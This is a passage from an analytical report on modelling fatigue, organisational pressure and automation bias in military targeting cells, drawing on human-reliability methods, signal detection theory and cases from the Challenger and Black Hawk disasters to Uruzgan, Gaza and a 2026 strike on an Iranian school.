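Tiredness, stress and haste often occur together, so a model needs a rule for combining them. One example is SPAR-H, a method for estimating human error in nuclear power plants. The online summary *SPAR-H* gives a base error rate of 0.01 for diagnosis, which means working out what is happening and what to do, and 0.001 for carrying out a known procedure. The analyst then multiplies the base rate by a number for each of eight factors.

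For diagnosis, high stress has a multiplier of 2, degraded fitness for duty (which includes fatigue) has 5, and barely adequate time has 10. Together they multiply the base rate by 100, which gives an error rate of 1.0, or certain failure. A few more bad conditions would give a probability above 1, which is impossible. When three or more factors are worse than normal, SPAR-H therefore applies a correction:

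error rate = (base × M) / [base × (M − 1) + 1]

M is the product of the multipliers, here 100. The result is 1/1.99, or about 0.50. The correction multiplies the odds of an error instead of its probability. A base rate of 0.01 means odds of 1 to 99, and multiplying by 100 makes them 100 to 99, or roughly even.

*The SPAR-H Human Reliability Analysis Method* explains that the adjustment is meant to reduce double counting where factors overlap. For instance, too little time causes stress, so counting both in full may exaggerate their effect. An early draft, Idaho National Engineering & Environmental Laboratory's *SPAR HRA Worksheet* (1999), simply multiplied all the factors. Other rules are possible, and the table applies four of them to the same inputs, for an officer who has to diagnose forty files.

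| Combining rule | Error rate | Expected errors in 40 files |
|---|---|---|
| Use only the worst factor | 0.10 | 4 |
| Add the separate increases | 0.15 | 6 |
| Multiply, with SPAR-H's correction | 0.50 | 20 |
| Multiply, without correction | 1.00 | 40 |

If the officer is tired and short of time but not under high stress, only two factors are worse than normal, so the correction doesn't apply and the error rate is 0.01 × 5 × 10, or 0.50. High stress adds a third factor, which brings in the correction, and the rate is still about 0.50. An analyst might conclude that stress hardly matters to someone who is already tired and hurried, but the rate stays about the same because the correction starts at the third factor.

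The multipliers are uncertain as well. Boring and Blackman (2007), in *The Origins of the SPAR-H Method's Performance Shaping Factor Multipliers*, found that the method's main documents did not clearly explain where the numbers came from. Most go back to a 1983 handbook by Swain and Guttmann. Swain told the Sandia researchers that the handbook's stress model came from reviews of nuclear plant accidents, and that later operational data had informally supported it. Takao, Takeda and Kitada (2022), in *Impact of Correlation between Performance Shaping Factors on Their Multipliers*, studied how links between the factors affect these numbers.

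Military models also lack data on how such effects combine. Miller and Lawton describe a 1986 model in which soldiers scored 85% of their expected hits if they had average mental ability, 65% after 24 hours of continuous operations and 10% after seven hours of intense heat. Multiplying these gives about 5% for a soldier of average ability under both conditions, but nobody had collected data to check that figure.

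### Which mistake the model predicts

SPAR-H predicts how often a person will be wrong, but not whether the officer will approve a strike on a civilian or dismiss a real launcher. Most such models have this gap, including one that the US Army built for simulated battalion commanders. Gillis, Hursh and colleagues (2000), in *Cognitive Behaviors for Computer Generated Forces*, calculate a commander's effectiveness from stress, experience and a forerunner of SAFTE, then convert it into the chance of a correct decision:

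P(correct) = e + (1 − e)/N

Here e is effectiveness as a fraction and N is the number of options, one of which is right. In effect, the commander knows the answer with probability e and otherwise picks at random. This treats effectiveness, which is mainly a score for mental speed, as the chance of knowing the answer.

The analyst's SAFTE score was 96.4% at 10 a.m. and 67.6% at 4 a.m. the next night. With two options, "combatant" and "civilian", the formula gives the analyst a 98.2% chance of being right in the morning and 83.8% at night. The analyst therefore misidentifies about 2% of civilians in the morning and 16% at night, and the same percentages of combatants. In signal detection theory, this means that sensitivity (d′) falls from 4.2 to 2.0, while the decision criterion (c) stays at zero because the formula has no term that could change it. The model can therefore represent fatigue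 making a person worse at telling combatants from civilians, but not more inclined to shoot.

The Army's battle simulation could predict when a commander would make a wrong decision, but the decision itself was an order that someone had written into the database beforehand.

The model also assumes that experience protects against stress, and that a perfectly experienced commander would feel no effect. Gillis and colleagues propose that experience cuts the harm from time pressure by 70% to 90%, a range they inferred from research on expert decision-making. The police officers Baldwin and colleagues studied only partly fit this pattern, since more training went with better overall scores but higher odds of one lethal error, a combination that a single accuracy score would hide.

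A model meant to prevent needless killing needs at least two performance-shaping functions, one for sensitivity (d′) and one for the criterion (c). Suppose a bad night lowers d′ from 2 to 1.7 and c from 0 to −0.15. The analysts in the invented cell, who see 100 combatants and 900 civilians, will misidentify 218 civilians instead of 143. They will still correctly identify 84 combatants, because their greater readiness to say "combatant" offsets their poorer discrimination, so a supervisor who counted only missed combatants would see no change.

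The National Research Council's *Modeling Human and Organizational Behavior* (1998), a review for the US Defense Department's simulation office, discusses modelling this readiness. For example, a model could represent anxiety by making a simulated person more likely to interpret neutral signals as threats. In effect, anxiety lowers a leader's criterion and obsessiveness raises it. An anxious platoon leader waiting in ambush might mistake a signal for the approaching enemy and fire too early, while an obsessive one might distrust the reports and wait too long.

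Modellers lacked measurements. The review found that most data on heat, noise and similar conditions gave only limits, such as how long people can safely do heavy work at a given temperature, and did not show how performance declines before the limit. Data on emotions were even scarcer. Experiments with students and police officers have since produced a few figures for the criterion.

### Checking simulated people against real ones

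Verification is checking that a program does what its authors intended, as Silverman's team did with the aiming routine. Validation is assessing how well the model represents reality. The National Research Council describes three levels of validation. Grounding means showing that the model's assumptions are reasonable. Calibration means adjusting the model until it fits real data. The strictest level is statistically comparing the model's predictions with real results obtained under comparable conditions.

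In 1998 few models of individual soldiers or units had passed a statistical comparison, and many had only been through grounding. Models of the body and a few models of specific weapons were the best tested. The review also found that developers often used expert opinion as their main source of numbers. It recommended using expert opinion only as a last resort, but Sandia relied on it eight years later.

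Gillis and colleagues compared their simulation with a real training battle. In the exercise, 41% of the vehicles on the US side survived. In the simulation, 50% survived under a tired commander and 68% under a rested one. However, the exercise and the simulation had different numbers of vehicles, and the comparison did not include how tired the real commander had been. The results show that sleep has a large effect in the model, but not that the size of the effect is realistic. The researchers call their work a proof of concept.

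Progress since then has been uneven. The National Academies' *Behavioral Modeling and Simulation* (2008) still presented validated models of behaviour as a critical need, and two years later Lotens and colleagues wrote that validation remained a concern. Models of a person's state have improved most. SAFTE, for example, was revised after the Army's sleep experiment. The nuclear industry has also gone further than most military modellers. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission helped fund an international study that compared predictions of human error from different methods with the performance of real crews in a simulator. For its newer method, it has collected human-error data from a wide range of published research. None of this work tests whether a model can predict a decision to use lethal force.

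How strict a test needs to be depends on what the designer wants to know. A designer choosing between two rosters only needs the model to rank them correctly, even if it overestimates both error rates, but needs accurate rates to promise that a cell will misidentify fewer than one civilian in a hundred. Either test should use people whose results the modellers did not use to build the model, and should compare predictions with observations separately for hits and false alarms.

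Language models offer a cheaper way to simulate personnel, since a developer can prompt one to act as an analyst at the end of a night shift and judge thousands of files. But the model is not sleep-deprived, so its answers depend on how its training text portrays tired people, and stories about exhausted soldiers may feature dramatic blunders more often than the small shifts that experiments find. The model may also have learned the results of published experiments, so repeating those would be a poor test of the simulation. A better test would give new files to sleep-deprived people and to the simulated analysts, then check whether both groups made the same kinds of mistake.

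## Organisational pressure

The performance-shaping functions in the last section take a person's condition as input. Organisational pressure can influence decisions without changing that condition. It is the set of incentives, quotas, tempo, orders and norms that favour some decisions over others, whatever the person's condition.

Suppose a sensor analyst starts work at 10 a.m. after a full night's sleep. SAFTE would give a score of about 96%, and the analyst's pulse is normal. A whiteboard lists how many targets each analyst has confirmed this week. Confirming a label takes one click, while rejecting it takes a written justification and a call to the supervisor. The supervisor has mentioned that the colonel expects a strike on the warehouse before dark. The software labels a truck "launcher", but the picture is poor. The analyst calmly clicks "confirm" because that is the norm in this cell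 for doubtful labels.

Rest or stress-management training would not change this decision, but removing the whiteboard might. Pressure often also causes stress and lost sleep, and the effects are then hard to separate. Pressure can also make staff more cautious. If a headquarters investigates every civilian death but never asks about missed launchers, its staff will probably approve fewer strikes and reject some that they should have approved.

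### How pressure turns into drift

*Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (Rasmussen, 1997) describes how everyday pressure moves an organisation towards an accident. It represents work as a point moving within three boundaries: economic failure, unacceptable workload and accidents. Managers push the work away from economic failure by demanding efficiency, and workers move it away from unacceptable workload by finding easier ways to do the job. Both movements take the work towards the accident boundary, and safety campaigns push back with varying success.

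In a targeting cell, the first boundary would be mission failure, for instance because launchers get away. Commanders ask for faster approvals to avoid that, and analysts look for steps they can drop. Everyone notices a backlog or an angry commander, but nobody can see how close the cell is to killing civilians by mistake. Rasmussen added that layers of protection can hide the danger. If a legal adviser usually catches doubtful files, an analyst can stop checking sources with no visible effect, while the adviser may be relying on the analyst's checks.

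Rasmussen's model explains why drift tends to go in one direction, but its distances and forces have no units. A modeller who uses it has to decide how strong each force is.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied how such movement comes to seem normal to the people involved. *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) examines the break-up of the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986, which killed its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a booster rocket joint that rubber rings were supposed to seal. Engineers had first found damage to a ring after a flight in 1981. They had not expected any, but they analysed it, concluded that the joint had enough margin, and accepted the damage. When they found more after later flights, they compared it with what they had already accepted. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance.

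The evening before the Challenger launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters advised against flying in such cold weather. NASA managers challenged the advice, and the company's own managers withdrew it. Vaughan found that managers had mostly followed the safety rules, although many people concluded that they had knowingly broken them to keep to the schedule. Less visibly, the schedule had raised the amount of evidence an engineer needed before a delay seemed reasonable. By that evening the engineers had to prove that the launch was unsafe, when ordinarily they would have had to show that it was safe.

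The same reversal could happen in the warehouse case. An officer who began the campaign asking for evidence that these people are fighters might end it asking for evidence that they aren't. In signal detection theory, the officer's decision criterion (c) would have fallen while sensitivity (d′) stayed the same.

### The 1994 Black Hawk shootdown

On 14 April 1994, two American F-15 fighters shot down two American Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard. The fighters were enforcing a no-fly zone, and the helicopters were carrying officials from several countries who worked with the local Kurds. An AWACS radar plane was controlling the airspace, and its crew had seen the helicopters on their screens earlier that morning. In *Friendly Fire* (2000), Scott Snook, a former US Army officer, asked how so many trained people could have let it happen.

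He found that several units had each moved away from the written procedures in ways that suited their own work. Orders required fighters to sweep the zone before anyone else flew in, but Army helicopter crews had come to enter without waiting. They also stayed on the radio frequency for aircraft on their way to the zone, so the fighter pilots could not hear them. They sent an identification code meant for use outside the zone, apparently unaware that a different one applied inside. When the lead fighter pilot reported a radar contact, a controller on the AWACS answered that he saw nothing there. The pilots flew past to look and mistook the Black Hawks for Iraqi Hind helicopters. The wingman radioed that he could see two helicopters, and his leader understood this as agreement that they were Hinds. The fighters fired about eight minutes after the first radar contact.

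Snook called the process practical drift, the slow separation of local practice from written procedure. It did no visible harm while the units hardly depended on one another. That morning they did depend on one another, and each acted as though the others still followed the original rules.

In a targeting cell, checking each team separately may therefore not be enough. An intelligence section that has stopped tracing its sources and a legal section that has stopped asking about them may both look efficient. The danger comes from the two together, and a test that follows a whole file through every step is more likely to find it.

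Vaughan and Snook both worked backwards from a disaster, which makes the steps towards it easy to recognise. Neither could compare the organisation involved with others that had drifted as far without an accident. Departures from procedure can also be improvements, since people who do a job every day sometimes know better than those who wrote the manual.

### Putting pressure into a model

A modeller can represent pressure in at least four ways, the simplest of which is a penalty for saying no. In the hypothetical cell from the earlier sections, analysts with a d′ of 2 watch 100 combatants and 900 civilians. If misidentifying a civilian is ten times as bad as missing a combatant, an analyst should call someone a combatant only when at least 91% sure.

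Suppose every refusal has unpleasant consequences for the analyst, such as paperwork or a supervisor's displeasure, and these weigh on them three times as much as missing a combatant. Each refusal then carries a 3-point penalty. Wrongly approving a civilian still carries 10 points, but it avoids the 3 points for refusing, leaving a net penalty of 7. The penalty for wrongly rejecting a combatant rises from 1 point to 4. The ratio of the two penalties therefore falls from 10:1 to 7:4, and the analyst will approve at 64% certainty that the person is a combatant.

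| Cost of refusing | Certainty needed | Criterion (c) | Combatants identified | Civilians misidentified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91% | 2.25 | 11 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 64% | 1.38 | 35 | 8 |

The analyst is as rested and calm as before, and as good at telling civilians from combatants. A commander who sees only the 35 identified combatants may think the cell has improved. If the penalty for refusing reached 10 points, the analyst would score best by approving everyone. The numbers are invented, and real people do not add up points, but the calculation shows why small penalties for refusing can matter when almost all the evidence is doubtful.

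A penalty for delay, by contrast, also affects sensitivity, because it discourages people from taking a longer look. This leads to the second way of representing pressure, a limit on review time.

Four reviewers on a 12-hour shift have 48 working hours between them. If the software nominates 100 targets, they have about 29 minutes for each. If it nominates 1,000, they have under three minutes. These figures assume no breaks or handovers and one reviewer per file. If every file needs two reviewers, the times fall by half, to about 14 minutes and less than a minute and a half. Software can easily produce ten times as many nominations, but the number of reviewers seldom rises to match. Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026) makes the general point that seeing farther and striking faster give a military organisation much more information to process.

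The loss of accuracy depends on how evidence builds up. In signal detection theory, if each look at a target is independent of the others, sensitivity rises with the square root of the number of looks. Suppose a 29-minute review gives a d′ of 2. A review a tenth as long would then give a d′ of 0.63, and at the midpoint criterion the cell would misidentify 338 of 900 civilians, up from 143. The real loss is probably smaller, because people look at the most informative evidence first and ten looks at the same poor image are far from independent.

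Reviewers can also divide their time unequally. If they spent one minute on each of 900 easy files, they would have almost 20 minutes for each of the 100 hard ones. This is sensible as long as the files that look easy really are, but a building listed in the database for years as part of a military base could look very easy even if the listing were wrong.

A short review impairs some judgements more than others. *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* (Summers, 2026) describes a division of labour in British targeting, in which a legal adviser considers whether the force could lawfully strike a target and a policy adviser considers whether it should. The legal question has established rules, so a hurried adviser can at least work through them. No fixed rule settles the policy question, which may depend on whether a lawful strike would enrage the people whose help the force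 needs. Some less harmful options that make a killing unnecessary, such as waiting or attempting a capture, come up only if someone has time to ask whether the force should strike.

The third way is to model how team members influence one another. Morris DeGroot's *Reaching a Consensus* (1974) provides a standard tool, in which each person repeatedly replaces their opinion with a weighted average of everyone's. Suppose an analyst is 60% sure that a man is a fighter, a supervisor is 95% sure, and the analyst weights both views equally. The analyst is now 77.5% sure, although nothing new has appeared on the screen. A legal adviser who then hears from both may think that two independent judgements agree, when the analyst's is partly copied from the supervisor's.

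Organisational pressure leads members of a cell to weight each other's opinions by rank, whereas a fair discussion would weight them by knowledge. A modeller can represent this by giving the commander's opinion a large weight on every subject, then checking how often one confident, mistaken senior officer persuades the whole cell.

### Overload that feeds on itself

The fourth representation is a feedback loop, in which overwork causes errors and the errors cause more work. Hubbard, Kott and Martin (2016), in *Inducing and Mitigating a Self-Reinforcing Degradation in Decision-making Teams*, model a headquarters that sends commands to units in the field. The headquarters has to deal with orders from above and with requests for decisions from the field. Some of its commands are wrong, and each wrong one produces new requests, because people in the field need to find out what to do instead.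 The model has two equations:

x₁(k + 1) = x₂(k) + u(k)

x₂(k + 1) = K · x₁(k) · f(x₁(k))

Here k counts the time steps, x₁ is the number of commands that the headquarters has to produce in one step, u is the number of orders from above, and x₂ is the number of requests from the field. K is the number of new requests that each wrong command causes. The error rate f depends on the workload:

f(x) = 1 − 1/(1 + e^((x − a)/b))

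This is an S-shaped curve. The error rate is low when the workload is low, reaches 50% when the workload is a, and approaches 100% as the workload rises further. A smaller b makes the change more sudden.

The table shows a headquarters receiving 60 or 66 orders per step, starting with no backlog. The headquarters gets half its commands wrong at a workload of 100 (a = 100), with b = 10, and each wrong command leads to two new requests (K = 2). A round is two steps, the time a wrong command takes to return as new requests.

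| Round | Workload with 60 orders | Commands wrong | Workload with 66 orders | Commands wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 2% | 66 | 3% |
| 3 | 63 | 2% | 73 | 6% |
| 5 | 63 | 2% | 77 | 9% |
| 7 | 63 | 2% | 86 | 20% |
| 8 | 63 | 2% | 101 | 53% |
| 9 | 63 | 2% | 173 | almost 100% |

With 60 orders, the headquarters stabilises and makes few mistakes. With 10% more, it collapses, though there is little sign of this in the first five rounds. The tipping point for these values is just under 64 orders. If field units could solve more problems themselves, so that each wrong command caused only one new request, the headquarters could handle 66 orders, with a workload of 69 and 4% of its commands wrong.

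Hubbard and colleagues also linked several such components into a hierarchy. As the load rose, performance again stayed almost constant at first and then fell quickly. An overloaded subordinate sent more queries upwards, which overloaded the superior, whose mistakes then overloaded the other subordinates. When the researchers added a component that moved work away from struggling members, performance collapsed at a higher load. In a more detailed version, urgent requests from teammates also took time away from a person's own decisions.

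The paper presents the model as a source of ideas to test, not as a forecast for any real organisation. It also notes that there is little experimental evidence of a trade-off between speed and accuracy in complex team decisions. The curve is implausible at its upper end, since people guessing between "combatant" and "civilian" would be right some of the time.

Targeting poses a more serious problem for the model, in which wrong commands come back as extra work and overload the headquarters. If a cell misidentifies a building and a missile destroys it, there may be no query. K would then be close to zero for the worst kind of error, and the cell could go on approving bad files without becoming overloaded. Its supervisors would see a smooth flow of work, which is another reason to count wrong approvals separately in a model.

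One of the paper's remedies would also be dangerous here. To prevent overload at headquarters, Hubbard and colleagues recommend command by negation, in which subordinates carry out a plan unless a superior stops them. If the superior is too busy to reply, the action goes ahead. That may be reasonable for moving supplies, but it would allow a strike to kill people because the superior had no time to review it.

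### Uruzgan, 2010

Three real cases test whether pressure is a useful concept, and the first has the fullest official record. On 21 February 2010, American helicopters fired on three vehicles carrying civilians in Uruzgan province, Afghanistan. The US military counted 15 or 16 dead, and elders from the passengers' villages counted 23. An American special forces team was on the ground some miles away, and a Predator drone crew in Nevada had followed the vehicles for more than three hours.

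Major General Timothy McHale, who investigated for the US military, found that the ground commander did not understand who was in the vehicles or where they were going. He blamed command posts for not giving the commander analysis showing that the vehicles were no threat, and the Predator crew for what he called "inaccurate and unprofessional reporting". The crew had ignored or played down information that the convoy was not an attacking force. General Stanley McChrystal, the commander in Afghanistan, reprimanded four officers and admonished two others.

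The transcript of the crew's conversations, reported in David Cloud's *Anatomy of an Afghan War Tragedy* (Los Angeles Times, 2011), shows how information changed on its way to the ground commander. Analysts in Florida, watching the same video, reported seeing children. The crew doubted this and complained that the analysts were quick to call out children but not rifles. As the information was passed along, the descriptions changed from children to adolescents, and then to people old enough to fight. When the convoy turned away from the American team, people took this as an attempt to outflank the team.

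The Predator crew were in no physical danger. They began to follow the convoy in the late afternoon, Nevada time, and the helicopters fired in the evening, close to the body clock's usual peak in alertness. The crew could still have been tired or stressed, since shift workers keep odd hours and they believed that American soldiers were at risk. But expectation seems a better explanation. Everyone had heard early on that the convoy was a hostile force, and each person passed on the version of the evidence that fitted that belief.

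In DeGroot's terms, the crew gave much weight to the expected strike and very little to the analysts in Florida. The analysts' sensitivity was good enough, because they saw the children. Better video would have helped less than giving the analysts a direct line to the ground commander. The case is weak evidence of drift because it shows pressure distorting only a single decision.

### Gospel and Lavender in Gaza

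Israel's Gospel system recommends buildings and other structures as targets, and Lavender helps to identify people as suspected members of armed groups. Aviv Kochavi, who was chief of staff of the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) during the war of May 2021, said publicly in 2023 that the military used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that the new technology had produced 100 a day during that war. The two sides give conflicting accounts of the rest of the case.

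*Lavender* (2024), by the journalist Yuval Abraham for the Israeli magazine +972, contains the most detailed allegations, based on interviews with six unnamed intelligence officers. They said Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants early in the war. After a sample check found the system was right about 90% of the time, the army allowed officers to adopt Lavender's lists without examining the underlying data. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm the person was male. Officers said that in the first weeks the military accepted the deaths of 15 to 20 civilians in a strike on a junior militant, and more than 100 for some senior commanders.

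The IDF denied most of this. It said it does not use an AI system to identify terrorists or predict who is one, and described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence. According to the IDF, analysts must examine each target independently, and officers assess the expected civilian harm for each strike and do not attack if that harm would be excessive. *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters* (New York Times, 2024) reported an order of 7 October 2023 that let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilian lives in a strike. In response, the military acknowledged that its rules had changed after the Hamas attack that day, but maintained that its forces had followed the law.

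Both sides could be describing the same cell, because an officer can spend 20 seconds on a file and still satisfy a rule that requires an independent examination. Records of how long each file stayed open would help settle the dispute, but neither side has published any.

If the officer's account is accurate, lack of time cannot be the whole explanation. He said he handled dozens of targets a day. Reviewing sixty targets at 20 seconds each takes 20 minutes, so he could have spent several minutes on each unless he had many other duties. He also said that, as a human, he added nothing except a stamp of approval. On this account, the organisation had already decided to trust the list, so a longer review would have served no purpose. A model that represented pressure only as a limit on review time would leave out the effect of that decision.

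The officers also described ordinary pressure, with superiors shouting for more targets. One said the number of people on the list depended on where the army set the bar for calling someone a Hamas operative. That bar is a decision criterion, and in this account the organisation set it for everybody at once. If the 10% error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people were not militants, not counting anyone who lived with them. Lowering the bar would raise that share because the added names would have the weakest evidence.

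Dorsey and Bo treat the reported Israeli practice as a case in which speed, cognitive bias and system errors can together distort human oversight. Their argument is about how such systems can affect their users, and it relies on the same contested reporting. The changes to the rules on civilian deaths, as far as the military has confirmed them, were also deliberate decisions rather than drift.

### The 2026 campaign against Iran and the Minab school

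The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. CSIS reports that the US military used the Maven Smart System to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and calls this ten times what had been possible before Maven. A fresh 15-minute review of each of 1,000 targets would have taken 250 hours, or about 21 reviewers on 12-hour shifts, which the US military could certainly have staffed. It also had years to prepare files on fixed sites in Iran. The number of strikes therefore doesn't show how carefully anyone reviewed the targets, or when.

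That morning, American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab. Frankel (2026), in *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago*, calls the strike the deadliest reported of the war. Iranian state media put the death toll at 168, according to Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. The local prosecutor's final figure was 156, including 120 pupils, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026).

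The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. It had once been inside the base's perimeter, but a wall was built to separate them sometime between 2013 and 2016, according to satellite images that Amnesty International analysed and Air Force Times described. By 2026 the school had its own website.

The UN's independent fact-finding mission on Iran examined the strike and reported in September that there were "reasonable grounds" to believe the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks. Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026) quotes the mission's description of the school as clearly identifiable. The Associated Press adds that the mission thought the missiles had hit the building they were aimed at, which would rule out a stray shot at the base but not a mistake about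 what the building was. The mission also held that the failure to update the targeting database went beyond negligence. Its report is not legally binding, and the White House and the State Department rejected it.

The US military's own inquiry is known only through the press. Stewart and Ali (2026) recall in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* that Reuters reported on 5 March that an initial investigation had found American forces likely to be responsible for the school strike. According to Futurism, The New York Times then reported a preliminary finding about the cause, which was that officers at US Central Command had worked out the coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency. A US official and a person familiar with the targeting told The Washington Post (2026) that the initial inquiry pointed to an American strike.

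The Decoder, relaying the Los Angeles Times, later reported that an analyst had recorded changes at the site years before the war. Investigators reportedly found that the people who prepared the strike had missed the note and that the systems holding the information were not connected. This resembles the Black Hawk case, in which one part of the organisation knew something that another part needed.

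Whether AI contributed is still unclear. In March, unnamed sources told Semafor that people and old information were to blame (*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*). In October, Bloomberg reported that the Pentagon's nearly finished report blamed flawed intelligence, out-of-date imagery and an overreliance on AI. Crust News, a small outlet hostile to the Trump administration, relayed that account. The two versions may not conflict, since people can be blamed for relying too much on software. But "overreliance" could mean that Maven nominated the school, that staff assumed the software had checked the imagery, or something else. None of the published accounts establishes that an AI system selected the building. If Maven drew on the same database, it would have repeated an error that people had left uncorrected for about a decade.

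The role of pressure is just as uncertain. A thousand targets in a day could easily have discouraged anyone from ordering a new satellite image of a familiar base. Semafor notes that comparing old and new images would have shown the walls and a separate entrance, but that it was unclear whether anyone had asked for a comparison. Without one, reviewers would have had little reason to doubt the entry, and even a rested reviewer with 29 minutes might have approved it. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) regards the use of old intelligence as a failure to take all feasible precautions, but that failure may have started long before the tempo rose.

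The inquiry itself seems to have been under pressure. CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026) cited three sources in July who said that leaders had held off on ordering the intelligence review that normally follows such a strike. Bloomberg reported in October that advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had told staff the findings would stay unpublished until after the midterm elections on 3 November. An organisation that can put off learning about its worst error for that long has little chance of correcting the practice behind it while the war continues.

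Congress could act as the counter-pressure in Rasmussen's model, but it has had little information to act on. In March, more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether Maven had identified the school as a target. NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don’t Know How AI Is Being Used* found that the leading members of the House Armed Services Committee did not clearly understand how the military was using AI in Iran. Its chairman, Mike Rogers, said he already had enough to deal with and was not looking for that kind of detail.

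On 16 September the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the House of Representatives, held a hearing in Washington on military AI. The notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, 2026), lists five witnesses, from Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, a governance institute and a university ethics centre, and none from the Pentagon or Palantir. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports the witnesses' warning that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-supported decisions. This is expert opinion about a general risk, and the hearing did not establish what went wrong at Minab.

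The military responds to such warnings by saying that people decide. According to a speaker at a CFR event, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, has confirmed that his command uses AI but says that humans make the final decisions to strike. That may well be true of every strike in the campaign, including the one on the school. His statement leaves out how long those people had to decide, what would have happened to them if they had refused, and whether the file in front of them was up to date.

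## Reliance on machine recommendations under fatigue and time pressure

Human approval of strikes protects civilians only if the approvers can tell good recommendations from bad ones, even when tired or rushed.

Automation bias covers two kinds of error. An error of commission is following a machine's recommendation when available evidence shows it to be wrong. In the warehouse case, an analyst would make one by confirming the label "launcher" on a truck that visibly carries a drill. An error of omission is missing something because the machine did not flag it, such as overlooking the family in the yard because the software drew no box round them.

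Complacency means checking the software's output too little. Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019), in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, explain that it is most likely when a system is highly reliable and people have other tasks to do by hand. An analyst can be complacent for months without making a mistake, as long as the software is right. Some researchers therefore compare how often people check with how often they should. An analyst who looks at all the evidence can still show automation bias by discounting whatever contradicts the software.

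Algorithm aversion is rejecting a machine's recommendation when following it would have been better. People may do this after seeing an algorithm make mistakes, according to research by Dietvorst and colleagues cited in *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations* (2026).

Reasonable trust differs from all of these. Suppose the software has been right about 99 of the last 100 trucks in similar images, and nothing in the current image contradicts its label. An analyst who accepts the label is not biased, even if the label turns out to be wrong. It can also be rational to spend less time on a reliable system and more on other work. Kahn and colleagues attribute errors to the organisation, not to operator bias, when a headquarters has caused them by ordering staff to trust software more than its accuracy warrants.

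### How both errors can kill

Automation bias can kill civilians when an officer accepts a wrong "combatant" label, but accepting a wrong "civilian" label lets a fighter go. Aversion endangers civilians when the label is "civilian", since an officer who dismisses a correct one may approve a strike on a family. Kahn and colleagues class the Vincennes shootdown as aversion because Aegis had the right data, but the crew may have misread the data rather than chosen to reject it.

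The invented cell from earlier sections can show the size of these effects. The example has 100 combatants, 900 civilians and analysts with a d′ of 2. Suppose the cell acquires software that correctly labels 90% of combatants and 90% of civilians, and that the software's mistakes are unrelated to the analysts'.

| How the analysts use the software | Combatants identified | Civilians misidentified |
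|---|---|---|
| Ignore it | 84 | 143 |
| Always follow it | 90 | 90 |
| Follow it only when the label is "combatant" | 98 | 219 |
| Follow it only when the label is "civilian" | 76 | 14 |

Aversion to the software does harm here, because analysts who ignore it misidentify 53 more civilians than analysts who always follow it. But analysts do worst when they defer to the software whenever it labels someone a combatant and otherwise use their own judgement. The software labels as combatants 90 people whom the analysts would call civilians, and 76 of them really are civilians. It is right 90% of the time overall but wrong about 84% of this group, because civilians are so much more common than combatants. Real results would be less clear-cut, since a blurred image can mislead both the software and the analyst.

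### Cadets and aircraft

Kahn and colleagues compared 236 West Point cadets, surveyed in 2025, with 702 members of the public from nine countries, surveyed in 2022. Everyone in the public group had attended university and was 25 or younger. Participants had 10 or 7 seconds to decide from an aircraft's wings, wing tips and tail whether it belonged to their own forces or an adversary. In most trials they then received advice from what they believed was an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right.

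The main analysis used the easier trials, in which people could check the AI's advice against a guide. Cadets switched to a wrong answer in 20 of 516 trials (3.9%), and members of the public did so in 143 of 1,592 (9.0%). These totals appear to include all the easier trials with AI advice, about half of which gave correct advice that could not mislead anyone. Counting only trials with wrong advice, and adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and views of AI, gave rates of 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public.

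Even those rates include people who had already made the same mistake as the AI and so did not switch answers. In practice rounds, the cadets were right 77% of the time and the public 52%, which is barely better than guessing. If each group was as accurate in the main trials as in practice, and half the advice was wrong, the cadets gave up a correct answer in about 10% of the cases where the AI contradicted it, and the public in about 35%.

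The results on aversion are harder to interpret. The paper reports that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of trials and the public in 45.1%, and concludes that aversion was far more common than bias. The cadets' figure represents 229 of 516 trials, but only about 258 of those trials should have had correct advice, so the cadets would have rejected almost nine-tenths of it. The count probably includes cadets who already had the right answer and had no reason to switch. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer. The 44% is therefore a poor estimate of how often an officer would reject a sound recommendation.

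Cadets also switched nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested (8.5%) as when they described it as still in testing (4.6%). The public hardly distinguished between the two. It is good for officers to pay attention to test results, but this protects civilians only if the description is true. In this experiment the description was uninformative, because "tested" advisers were wrong as often as the others.

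The study supports the claim that these cadets were harder to mislead than young members of the public. It cannot show that military training was the reason, since the cadets also knew more about AI and were better at the task. Fewer than half of the 529 cadets invited took part, and none was yet an officer. The time limit varied only between 10 and 7 seconds, and the visible part of the aircraft varied too, so the results do not show how much time pressure mattered. The experiment also could not detect errors of omission.

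### A robot that guessed

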